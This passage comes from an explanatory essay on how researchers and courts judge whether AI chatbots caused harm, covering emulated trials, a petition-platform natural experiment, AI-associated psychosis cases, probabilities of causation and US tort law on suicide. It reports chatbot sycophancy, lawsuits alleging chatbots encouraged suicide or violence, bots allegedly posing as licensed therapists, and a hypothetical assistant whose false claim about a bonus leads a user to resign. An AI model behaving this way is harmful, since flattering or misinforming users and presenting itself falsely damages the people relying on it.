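She can make the adjustment in the fourth step by giving some people more weight than others. Suppose the data contain 100 distressed people, of whom 40 start using a chatbot, and 100 contented people, of whom 10 do. Distressed people make up four-fifths of the new users but half of the whole sample. If she counts each distressed new user 2.5 times and each contented one 10 times, the new users represent 100 people of each kind. She then applies the same method to the people who did not start, which gives the two groups the same mix of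 distressed and contented people. The method can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

Without a clear time zero, researchers can introduce biases of their own. Hansford and colleagues give the example of hormone replacement therapy. An observational study compared women already taking hormones with women who were not, and suggested that hormones protected against heart disease. A later randomised trial found that they increased the risk. When other researchers reanalysed the observational data by comparing women who started hormones with women who did not, they found an increase similar to the trial's. The original comparison had tended to leave out women who developed heart disease soon after starting treatment. A study of people who have used a companion chatbot for a year would have the same flaw, because it would miss anyone who became ill in the second month and stopped using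 it.

Using later information to define the groups causes a related problem. If a "regular user" is someone who used a chatbot for six months, then every regular user must have survived for six months. In a study of chemotherapy that Hansford and colleagues describe, an analysis with this kind of mistake gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, so the outcome occurred in the treated group at little more than half the rate in the comparison group. An emulated trial showed no benefit, with a ratio of 1.12 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.96 to 1.28. Such mistakes are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a review that found at least one bias due to design in 70 per cent of 200 observational studies of drug treatments.

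### No change in average depression

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, applied the method to three waves of a survey of American adults, conducted between June 2024 and January 2025. They assessed 19,099 people at baseline, of whom 15 per cent used generative AI at least several times a week. At follow-up, the change in depression scores was 0.18 points lower among these frequent users than among other people, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.94 to 0.59. The difference was not significant, and the interval excludes an average increase of more than about 0.6 points on the 27-point scale.

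The result makes it more likely that confounding or reverse causation explains the link in the team's own one-time survey. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they defined heavy use differently and the earlier estimate of 1.08 points also had a wide interval (0.55 to 1.62). But the emulated trial is stronger evidence about cause, since it measured depression after AI use.

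Its main weakness is dropout. Only 3,109 people, or 16.3 per cent of those assessed at baseline, returned for the follow-up. Suppose that AI raised the depression scores of one frequent user in ten by 10 points and did not affect the rest. The true average effect would be 1 point, but if the people who got worse felt too low to answer another survey, the follow-up would show no effect. Weighting can correct for characteristics that people reported at baseline, but not for a later deterioration that stopped them from responding. People also leave online survey panels for many reasons unrelated to their mood, so the dropout may have caused little bias, but with so many people missing it is hard to be confident either way.

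The study could also have missed harm to a few people. If AI raised the scores of one frequent user in fifty by 10 points, the average would rise by only 0.2, well within the study's interval. Perlis and colleagues looked for such differences with causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for groups in which an effect is larger or smaller, and found no significant variation. But if frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, only about 470 remained, too few to reveal a small vulnerable group. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the team as acknowledging that the method "cannot rule out substantial effects in a very small subset of individuals".

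The study also covers AI use of every kind, including use for work, so conversations about personal problems could be harmful without changing the average for all frequent users much. Because the study measured depression, it provides only indirect evidence about psychosis or suicide.

### Launches and model changes as natural experiments

People in an emulated trial still decide whether to use a chatbot, so the researcher has to adjust for their reasons. In a natural experiment, something outside people's control changes their exposure. A company's launch schedule can do this, because a user's distress does not determine when a product reaches their country.

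Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used a launch on the petition website Change.org. In 2023 the site gave people in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool for drafting petitions, and Australians got it eleven weeks later. The researchers compared the changes in the two sets of petitions, a method called difference-in-differences:

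effect = (change in the three countries) − (change in Australia).

For example, if petitions grew by 60 words in the three countries and by 6 in Australia, the estimated effect would be 54 words. Subtracting the Australian change removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as wider use of ChatGPT. The method assumes that, without the tool, petitions in the three countries would have changed as much as Australian ones did. The researchers checked that the trends were parallel before the launch, which makes this assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

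Access to the AI tool made the typical petition about 54 words longer, an increase of roughly half, but there was no sign that petitions became more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. The text of the petitions alone would therefore have been a poor surrogate for their success.

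A chatbot company could create a similar opportunity by releasing a memory feature in one country before another. Researchers could then compare changes in outcomes such as psychiatric admissions, although small effects on rare outcomes would again be hard to detect. When a company changes its model everywhere on the same day, researchers have no equivalent of Australia for comparison and must rely on an interrupted time series, as in the research on suicide.

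Without a comparison, the timing of a model change can be misleading. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, identified 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. In 24 cases, clinicians recorded the interaction after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. But more than half of the study period came after that date, and both chatbot use and clinicians' awareness were probably growing. Bergson and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the increase to the model.

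### Would clinics already have noticed?

The term "AI psychosis" can suggest that AI caused the illness, and researchers disagree about whether to use it. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that it groups together quite different conditions. They distinguish the content of a delusion from its form, or the kind of experience it is. People with different disorders may believe that their neighbours are spying on them, and likewise a delusion about a chatbot doesn't reveal which disorder a person has. It also doesn't show that the chatbot caused the disorder. Torous points out that people have long had delusions about radio and television without anyone concluding that the devices made them psychotic.

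Au Yeung and colleagues reply that chatbots are different because they can help build a delusion, with each response adding to what the user has just written. They think a recognised category might lead clinicians to ask about chatbot use and help regulators keep track of cases. But they prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis", since nobody has established that chatbots cause psychosis.

Torous and two colleagues divide the cases by the chatbot's role. Each role implies a different counterfactual, as the table shows. Bergson and colleagues used these roles to classify the 28 patients they found by searching the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

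| Role of the chatbot | What would probably have happened without it | Patients at Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | The person would not have become psychotic | 3 |
| Amplifier | Existing symptoms would have been milder | 18 |
| Co-author | The person would not have developed a harmful story, or acted on it | 0 |
| Object | The person would have become ill anyway, with different delusions | 6 |

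One patient did not fit any of the roles.

Torous expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but none came. He concludes that chatbots are very rarely catalysts for psychosis. A broader argument is that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so clinics would already be seeing more cases if chatbots induced psychosis in healthy people.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the effect. A region of 1.4 million people, like Central Denmark, would have 420 new cases of psychosis a year if 30 in every 100,000 residents developed it for the first time. If half the residents use chatbots and have the same underlying risk as everyone else, 210 of those cases would occur among users even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots doubled the risk, the region would have 630 cases, and its clinics would almost certainly notice. If chatbots raised the risk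 by 10 per cent, there would be 21 extra cases. Nobody would notice that increase, because chance alone can move a yearly total of 420 up or down by about 40.

The absence of a wave of patients is therefore good evidence against a large effect on healthy users, but it can't rule out a small one. An increase of 10 per cent could affect many thousands of people worldwide. Clinicians may also see such patients without recognising the cause. Torous says that people are not coming to hospital and blaming AI, but someone with a delusion often doesn't realise that it is one, and many doctors don't ask about chatbots.

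Only 3 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients fell into the catalyst group, which seems to support Torous, but 17 were having their first psychotic episode. These numbers may differ partly because Bergson and colleagues defined a catalyst more narrowly. Torous describes a catalyst as triggering psychosis in someone with no history of psychotic illness, whereas Bergson and colleagues required the person to have been healthy before. Most of their patients had already taken psychiatric medication, so a person with a history of anxiety whose first psychosis began after weeks of chatting might not have counted. Even so, chatbots did not necessarily trigger the first episodes, because people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially drawn to chatbots.

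The raters also had to infer the chatbot's role in each case from clinical notes, without knowing how the patient would have done without it. In some cases the chatbot's influence may have been indirect. Torous describes people who stay up all night talking to an AI and withdraw from their friends, which can trigger psychosis in someone with a genetic predisposition. If that person would otherwise have slept normally and stayed well, both the chatbot and the predisposition caused the illness.

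## From group averages to one person's decision

The clinicians at Vanderbilt had to assess how each patient would have fared without a chatbot. A relative or a judge must do the same for one person, but a published average measures the effect across a group. Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2014), in *Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts*, distinguish the effects of causes, which most experiments study, from the causes of effects. They argue that inferring the causes of effects needs its own framing and possibly different data.

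*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) illustrates the difference with Ann, who has a headache. In a hypothetical trial, headaches clear within half an hour for 30 per cent of people who take aspirin and 12 per cent of people who don't. If Ann is still deciding whether to take an aspirin, those two figures are what she needs. But if she has already taken one and her headache has cleared, the trial can't show whether the aspirin cured her, because hers may have been one of the headaches that clear by themselves.

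### The probability of necessity

For Petra, the probability of necessity is the chance that she would have stayed without the chats, given that she chatted and resigned.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns unhappy office workers either to talk to an assistant or not. Within a month, 50 per cent of those who talk to it resign, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The trial does not show how many workers would have acted differently in the other group. The table gives three possible breakdowns of 100 workers that fit these results.

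| What the workers would do | Fewest resignations caused | In between | Most resignations caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resign with or without the chats | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Resign only with the chats | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Resign only without the chats | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Stay with or without the chats | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Probability of necessity | 20/50 = 40% | 35/50 = 70% | 50/50 = 100% |

Every column produces 50 resignations with the chats and 30 without them, so the trial can't distinguish between the columns. Only 30 workers would have resigned without the chats, so the chats caused at least 20 of the 50 resignations. The chats could have caused all 50, because 70 workers would have stayed without them.

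Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general result. If the outcome rate is p1 among the exposed and p0 among the unexposed, the probability of necessity lies between

max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) and min(1, (1 − p0) / p1).

They also show that this is the narrowest range the two rates allow. A larger trial would measure the 50 and 30 per cent rates more precisely, but the range would still run from 40 to 100 per cent. For Ann, the range is 60 to 100 per cent.

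The probability would be exactly 40 per cent if the chats never kept anyone from resigning. Epidemiologists often make this "no prevention" assumption about harmful exposures. It may be reasonable for a poison, but a chatbot can calm one worker and encourage another to resign.

Because chats can cause some resignations and prevent others, an average effect of zero can be consistent with any probability that the chats caused a particular resignation. If 30 per cent of workers resign in both groups, the formula gives a range from 0 to 100 per cent. The chats may have changed nothing, or, for every 100 workers, they may have caused all 30 resignations and kept 30 other workers from resigning.

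The upper limit falls below 100 per cent only when the two rates add up to more than 100 per cent. Serious harms are much rarer than that, so a trial of a rare harm could never show, by itself, that the exposure probably didn't cause the harm in a particular case.

### Why courts look for a relative risk above 2

The lower limit can also be written in terms of the relative risk (RR), which is p1 divided by p0:

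(p1 − p0) / p1 = 1 − p0 / p1 = 1 − 1/RR.

This is more than one half whenever the relative risk is more than 2. The exposure is then more likely than not to have caused any given case among the exposed, provided there is no confounding and the person resembles the people in the study. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer* quotes an American ruling from 1982, *Cook v. United States*, that applied this rule to people who developed the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome after a swine flu vaccination.

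The rate ratios from research on suicide contagion are far below 2. The ratio of 1.13 for all suicides after news of a celebrity's suicide gives a lower limit of 1 − 1/1.13, or about 12 per cent. The ratio of 1.30 for suicides by the reported method gives about 23 per cent. These ratios compare whole populations, including people who never saw the news. If only half the population saw the news and it affected only them, a 13 per cent rise overall would mean a 26 per cent rise in that half, and the lower limit for them would be about 21 per cent.

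If the lower limit is 12 per cent, the probability that the news influenced a particular death could still be above 50 per cent. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, makes this point about any relative risk below 2. Such a figure alone doesn't settle whether causation is more likely than not, and a court has to weigh it with the other evidence. A relative risk above 2 is enough to make causation probable, but it isn't necessary.

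The number of extra cases can also understate how many people an exposure affected. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 would have done so without the radiation. The relative risk is 24/18, or 1.33, so the lower limit is 25 per cent.

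The radiation might have given six soldiers leukaemia and had no effect on the rest. Or it might have brought all 24 cases forward by five years. In that case, without the radiation, the six soldiers who fell ill in the last five years would still have been healthy at the end of the 20 years, and the other 18 would have fallen ill five years later. The radiation would then have harmed all 24, although it added only six cases.

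Greenland and Robins conclude that using the share of extra cases to estimate the probability that the exposure contributed to an illness will bias a court against plaintiffs. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, calls confusing these two quantities one of the most common errors experts make, and reports that it has entered precedents and legislation.

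Chats could mislead a researcher in the same way if they made every resignation happen three months earlier. A count of resignations at the end of the year would include only a few extra people and wouldn't show the effect on everyone else.

### Finding the right comparison group

Figures from a trial apply to Petra only if she resembles the people in it and her decision to use the chatbot gives no further clue to what she would have done without it. Dawid and colleagues explain that the second condition would fail for Ann if she took aspirin only when she felt really ill, because taking it would then suggest that her headache was worse than average.

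Ignoring this can greatly inflate the estimate. In the survey described earlier, 12 per cent of chatbot users and 4 per cent of other workers resigned, but 10 per cent of the users would have resigned anyway. The raw relative risk of 3 suggests a probability of at least 67 per cent, but the correct lower limit is (12 − 10)/12, or 17 per cent.

Tian and Pearl show that researchers can correct the estimate by combining a survey with a randomised trial. Suppose half of all workers choose to use the chatbot, and a trial finds that 7 per cent of workers resign when none of them can use it. Of the workers who normally avoid the chatbot, 4 per cent resign. Without it, 10 per cent of the users would therefore resign, since the average of 4 and 10 is 7.

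Information about a person can also change the answer completely. Suppose a quarter of the workers in the invented trial were already planning to leave when it began. The overall rates of 50 and 30 per cent could then break down as follows.

| Workers | Resign with the chats | Resign without them | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 30% | 40% to 100% |
| Already planning to leave | 95% | 90% | 5% to 11% |
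| Not planning to leave | 35% | 10% | 71% to 100% |

Petra says she had been thinking of leaving since the spring. If she had a real plan, the chats probably didn't change her decision, but if she was only grumbling, they probably did. The sisters could look for job applications or emails from before the first chat to help determine which was true.

This breakdown is useful even if nobody can find out which group Petra belonged to. A formula in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) combines the two groups and narrows her range from 40–100 per cent to 40–58 per cent. The paper also shows that data on an intermediate step between exposure and outcome can lower the upper limit. But each further detail leaves fewer people in the trial who resemble Petra, so the estimated rates become less reliable.

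### What a chat log adds

A log can provide evidence about Petra herself. Suppose she writes on Monday that she will stay until her December bonus. On Thursday the assistant tells her, wrongly, that the company must pay the bonus even if she leaves early. She resigns on Friday, and her letter asks for the bonus.

This sequence fits Mohiyeddini's rule for inferring influence because her plan changed after the reply and her letter relies on the reply's false claim. That claim also removed the only reason she had given for waiting. Her Monday message is especially useful because, like the first rating in a persuasion experiment, it records her intention before the reply.

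The log still doesn't show what she would have done without the assistant. Her manager might have insulted her on Friday morning, and she might have resigned over that and asked for the bonus as an afterthought. So investigators also need evidence from outside the log, such as her messages to friends and what her colleagues remember of that day.

A detail in the log is evidence of influence only if it is more likely to appear when the chats made the difference than when they did not. Suppose an investigator starts with a 40 per cent probability that the chats made the difference, or odds of 2 to 3. If a sequence like Petra's is five times as likely when they did, the odds become 10 to 3, or about 77 per cent. Nobody has measured this ratio for chat logs, so the investigator has to guess it.

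### Replaying the conversation

To test what a safer model would have told Petra, a developer can give the original model and the safer one the log up to her question on Thursday and collect a thousand replies from each. If 800 of the original model's replies contain the false claim about the bonus, compared with 20 of the safer model's, the safer model would very probably have given Petra different advice.

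*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar test using conversations between people and an AI coach. The researchers rewrote one message from a participant and kept everything before it the same. The coach's next response changed in the predicted direction with four models from three companies. The researchers replayed single messages because conversations with fully simulated participants had turned out differently from those with real people.

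Once the safer model gives a different reply, Petra's actual next message no longer fits the conversation. A language model could play her part, but the result would show only what the simulated Petra does. The developer could also recruit people to read the log and imagine themselves in her place, but that would again produce an average, and possibly an exaggerated one. In the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the effect on people's willingness to make peace was two to three times as large for imagined conflicts as for real ones.

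Even on the model's side, rerunning a conversation shows what the model tends to reply, which may differ from what it would have replied on that occasion. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, study this problem with AI agents that control a wireless network. Their method infers the hidden conditions of a particular run from what happened, then generates a set of outcomes that could have followed a different request. After calibration, the set has a high probability of containing the outcome that would have occurred, and the method has significant advantages over rerunning the agent. Nobody could calibrate a simulation of Petra this way, because nobody observes what a person would have done otherwise.

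### Asking people what influenced them

Petra can give her own account, but people are often wrong about what influenced them. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory instead of observing its cause.

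Other psychologists think this goes too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that many of the experiments demanded knowledge that participants couldn't have, because each participant had seen only one version of the situation and the effect appeared only when researchers compared groups. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may not have been wrong about the stockings either. If they looked from left to right and preferred the latest pair whenever it seemed no worse than the others, position affected their choice only indirectly.

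Smith and Miller's objection helps distinguish two things Petra might tell her sister. If she says "I had been thinking of leaving since the spring," she is reporting a memory of her own thoughts, which she is well placed to do and which old messages could confirm. "I would have resigned anyway" is a claim about how a week would have gone if events had been different. Knowing her own savings and temper gives her some insight into that, but neither she nor her sister can observe it.

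When she gives her account also matters. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thoughts more accurately while they are having them than when someone later asks them to explain their behaviour. Petra's messages from Thursday evening are therefore better evidence of what she was thinking than an explanation she gives in December. By then she may also have a motive to distort her account, for example if she is embarrassed to have taken a chatbot's advice or is suing the company that made it.

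### When something else would have been enough

So far, the chats count as a cause only if Petra would have stayed without them. This counterfactual test gives strange results in cases of overdetermination, where another factor would have been enough to produce the same outcome. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two factories that release waste into a lake at the same moment. Either release alone would make the water too dirty for the local treatment plant, and a village loses its water supply. The village would have lost its supply even if only one of the factories had released waste, so by the counterfactual test neither factory caused the loss.

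The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") avoids this result. A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. The first factory's waste and the treatment plant's limited capacity form such a set, and the waste is a necessary part of it. The same is true of the second factory's waste, so both are causes.

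Pre-emption is a kind of overdetermination in which one cause takes effect before another can. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, even if the shell would otherwise have killed him. The NESS test gives the same result, because the shell exploded too late to belong to any set of conditions that killed him.

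The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl take a different approach to actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event. Their definition keeps the counterfactual test but lets an investigator hold some facts as they were while removing the suspected cause. In the soldier's case, one such fact is that the shell did not kill him. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the bullet, the soldier lives, so the bullet is a cause.

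For the two factories, whether each release is a cause by itself depends on the version of the definition. In earlier versions, the investigator can also imagine that the other factory released nothing, which makes each release a cause. In Halpern's 2015 version, the investigator can hold facts fixed only as they really were, so the two releases together are the cause and each is part of it.

Decisions are harder to analyse in this way than pollution. Sarmiento and colleagues assume that the same conditions always produce the same result. Dawid and Musio point out that formal work on actual causation often makes this assumption and is not easy to adapt to probabilities. They add that Halpern admits he has not found a fully satisfying definition.

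Suppose Petra's manager emailed her on Thursday evening to cancel her bonus, and she would have resigned over the email alone. Under the counterfactual test, the chats would then not be a cause of her resignation. Under the NESS test they could still be a cause, but only if they would have been enough without the email. Tian and Pearl define a related probability of sufficiency, the chance that someone who had neither the exposure nor the outcome would have had the outcome if exposed. In the invented trial, it lies between 29 and 71 per cent. Petra's sister would have to show that the chats alone would have led Petra to resign, but nobody observed a week in which Petra had the chats and no email.

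## How courts decide whether a chatbot caused harm

If Petra sued the company behind the assistant, a court would have to reach a decision without being certain what she would otherwise have done. Courts deal with this uncertainty by giving one side the burden of proof. In a civil case, the plaintiff (the person who sues) has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm.

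The best-known lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots are American and rely mainly on tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm. Tort law splits causation into two parts. Cause in fact is whether the defendant's conduct made a difference to what happened. Proximate cause is whether the conduct and the harm are closely enough connected for the defendant to be liable.

### Did the conduct make a difference?

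Courts usually decide cause in fact with the but-for test, under which the defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A careless defendant can win on this point, as in the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968). Three night watchmen went to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty sent word that they should go home and see their own doctors, and one of the watchmen died of arsenic poisoning hours later. The judge found the hospital negligent but rejected the widow's claim, because treatment would almost certainly have come too late to save her husband.

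The judge compared what happened with a night on which the doctor examined the patient properly, rather than one on which there was no hospital. The but-for test removes only the wrongful part of the defendant's conduct, which is important in chatbot cases.

California uses a differently worded test, which asks whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence and wrongful death claims against OpenAI to depend on causation, and cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) for this test. In that case, a 12-year-old boy drowned in a lake on a trip with a friend's family. The trial judge's instructions used the term "proximate cause", and the jury found that the friend's parents had been negligent but that their negligence was not a proximate cause of his death. California's Supreme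 Court concluded that the term had probably misled the jurors into looking for whatever was nearest to the death in time and place. It cited an experiment in which 23 per cent of people misunderstood the term, some of them hearing it as "approximate cause".

California's standard jury instruction now describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases the judge adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so this test is usually no easier to satisfy than the but-for test.

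The two tests give different results when each of two causes would have been enough on its own to produce the harm, as with the two factories that polluted the same lake. Each factory can be a substantial factor even though the village would have lost its water without that factory's pollution. If the chats and the manager's email would each have been enough to make Petra resign, a California jury could still find that the chats were a cause.

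### Which consequences count?

Cause in fact alone would make people liable for far too much. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Suppose the assistant's false claim about the bonus leads Petra to resign, and a cyclist hits her and breaks her leg on the way to hand in her letter. Without the false claim she would have been at her desk. But careless advice about employment law is wrongful because it can cost people money, so the rule covers her lost bonus and not her broken leg.

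The defendant only needs to have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact events. Much of the argument is about intervening acts, which are things other people do between the defendant's conduct and the harm. An intervening act that nobody could reasonably have expected can end the defendant's liability, and lawyers then call it a superseding cause.

Another person's bad decision does not always relieve a defendant of liability. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to find him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station, even though it had only broadcast words and the teenagers had chosen how to drive. The court reasoned that reckless driving was what made the contest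 dangerous.

OpenAI has made a foreseeability argument in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, and OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned. The strength of that reply depends partly on what he wrote to the chatbot. Unlike the radio station, which could not hear its listeners, a chatbot company has a record of everything its users type, though the company may not have read it.

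### What experts may tell a jury

In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, plaintiffs generally need expert evidence of both general and specific causation. Before the jury hears an expert, the judge decides whether the expert's method is reliable. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) gave federal judges this role. A 2023 amendment to the federal rules made explicit that the side presenting the expert must show that the evidence more likely than not meets the standard. California judges have had a similar duty since *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012).

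A court may exclude an expert's opinion if the studies behind it, even sound ones, differ too much from the facts of the case. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with massive doses. The US Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to exclude the experts' opinions because there was "too great an analytical gap" between the data and their conclusion.

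An expert who argued from petition signatures to suicide would meet the same objection. The sycophancy experiments are slightly more relevant because they show that agreement from a chatbot changes how people see their own quarrels, but they measured intentions among ordinary adults. The research on suicide contagion measured deaths, but after news stories rather than chatbot conversations. A judge could reasonably admit or exclude an opinion that combines this evidence with psychiatric knowledge. A relative risk above 2 would strengthen the plaintiffs' position, but none of the studies of chatbot users gives such a figure for suicide.

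For specific causation, medical experts often list the possible causes of a patient's illness and then rule them out until one remains. This works badly for suicide, because depression, a bereavement and a conversation can all contribute to the same death, so evidence of depression doesn't rule out the conversation. California's courts don't require an expert to exclude every other conceivable cause, as an appeal court held in *Cooper v. Takeda Pharmaceuticals* (2015), a case about a diabetes drug and bladder cancer.

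A jury decided both levels of causation in *Tobin v. SmithKline Beecham* (2001), a case that resembles some of the chatbot lawsuits. A Wyoming man had killed three members of his family and himself within days of starting the antidepressant Paxil. In answer to separate questions, the jurors found that Paxil can cause some people to kill themselves or others, and that it was a cause of these deaths. They assigned 80 per cent of the fault to the manufacturer and 20 per cent to the man.

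Courts may require less scientific evidence that a conversation caused harm than that a drug did, because jurors know from experience that people can talk one another into things, but not what a molecule does to the brain. Defendants will answer that intuition about human friends is a poor guide to how a teenager responds to something they know is software. In the persuasion experiments, though, people responded to flattery just as much when they knew it came from an AI.

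### Why suicide used to end the inquiry

For a long time, American courts held that a suicide broke the causal chain. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally disturbed and died by suicide about eight months later. The US Supreme Court ruled that his own act was the proximate cause of his death, so his family recovered nothing from the railroad.

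Courts gave two main reasons for this rule. They saw suicide as a deliberate choice, and they thought a careless railway could not have expected it. The exceptions cover cases where one of these reasons does not apply.

Courts in many states allow a claim over a suicide if the defendant's wrongful act caused delirium, insanity or an uncontrollable impulse, because a person who could not understand or control what they were doing did not freely choose to die. The complaints about delusional chatbot users could fit this exception, but the plaintiff would have to prove that the chatbot caused the user's mental state, not just that the user was in that state while using it. The Vanderbilt clinicians, who had the patients' medical records, rarely concluded that a chatbot had triggered the psychosis.

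The second exception applies when the defendant had a duty to protect the person from suicide. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), a patient admitted after a suicide attempt died by suicide in the hospital. The hospital couldn't call his suicide an unforeseeable intervening act, because preventing it was the purpose of his stay. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a man they had advised. They were not professional therapists and had no control over him.

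A developer can argue that a general-purpose chatbot resembles the pastors in *Nally* more than the hospital. That comparison is weaker for a character that presents itself as a licensed therapist, as some on Character.AI allegedly did. It also doesn't fully answer a complaint that the chatbot made a suicidal person's condition worse, since *Nally* mainly concerned a failure to help.

### Urging another person to act

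A third exception concerns people who set out to cause suffering. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a widow and her children alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband in front of friends and business associates until he died by suicide. A California appeal court held that they could sue. A defendant who intends to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that distress is a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the victim could still control his actions. For negligent defendants, the court kept the older rule that a suicide breaks the chain of causation if the person understood the act and could have resisted it.

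This distinction is a problem for plaintiffs in chatbot cases. *Tate* helps them most if somebody intended the distress, and it is hard to attribute that intention to a language model or to show that a company had it. In most of the complaints, plaintiffs instead allege negligence and defective design, usually arguing that suicide was a foreseeable result of the design. This argument turns the old rule into a question of foreseeability for the jury.

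In the criminal case *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the defendant's conduct consisted only of words. In 2014 Michelle Carter, who was 17, repeatedly urged her 18-year-old boyfriend, Conrad Roy, to carry out his plan to die by suicide. During the attempt he became frightened and stopped. She told him over the phone to continue, and he died. A Massachusetts judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

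The judge based the finding of causation on the phone call, not on the weeks of messages before it. Roy had planned his death himself and might have attempted it without her messages. But he had stopped, and he resumed only after she told him to. His stopping gave the court unusually direct evidence of what he was inclined to do without her instruction. The prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, a much stricter standard than the one used in civil cases.

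The prosecution's evidence was weakest on the call, which nobody had recorded. The court relied heavily on a message in which Carter later described the call to a friend. A chat log would supply the exact words, but few logs will show a person clearly giving up the plan and then returning to it in response to the chatbot's reply.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the philosophers of law H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the chain between the first person's conduct and the harm. They explain that persuasion needs its own analysis because it works through the second person's choice. We can say that Carter got Roy to act without implying that he had no will of his own.

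Hart and Honoré give four features of cases where one person induces another to act. The second person understands what the first has said. The first person's words form at least part of the second person's reasons for acting. The second person forms the intention to act only after hearing those words. The first person intends the act to happen, unless the first person only gave advice.

Petra's case meets the first three conditions if her messages show that she decided to leave on Thursday evening because the assistant told her the bonus was safe. If she had already decided in the spring, the third condition fails and the assistant didn't induce her to resign, though it may still have helped her by drafting the letter. Hart and Honoré treat giving someone the means or opportunity to act as a separate kind of causal connection. This distinction is useful for the lawsuits because several complaints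 allege both encouragement and practical help. Whether practical help made a difference depends on how easily the person would have found it elsewhere.

The fourth condition matters less for chatbots than it might seem, because a system with no intentions can still fall within the exception for advice. But the causal claim can be much weaker under that exception, since an adviser may not care whether the other person acts.

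Courts have been reluctant to find that published works caused harm. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's music had led a 19-year-old listener to suicide, relying largely on the constitutional protection of speech. The court also distinguished the record from the radio contest in *Weirum*, because the musician had not interacted with particular listeners or urged them on in real time. A chatbot does interact with one person in real time, so this part of the reasoning favours the families.

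### Compared with which chatbot?

Someone who sues over a chatbot can bring several kinds of claim, each based on a different alleged wrong. For each claim, the court compares what happened with what would have happened without that wrong.

| Claim | Alternative for comparison | Causal question in Petra's case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A developer that took reasonable care | Would proper testing have caught the false claim about the bonus, and would she then have stayed? |
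| Design defect | The same assistant with a safer design | Would she have stayed if the assistant had told her to check her contract? |
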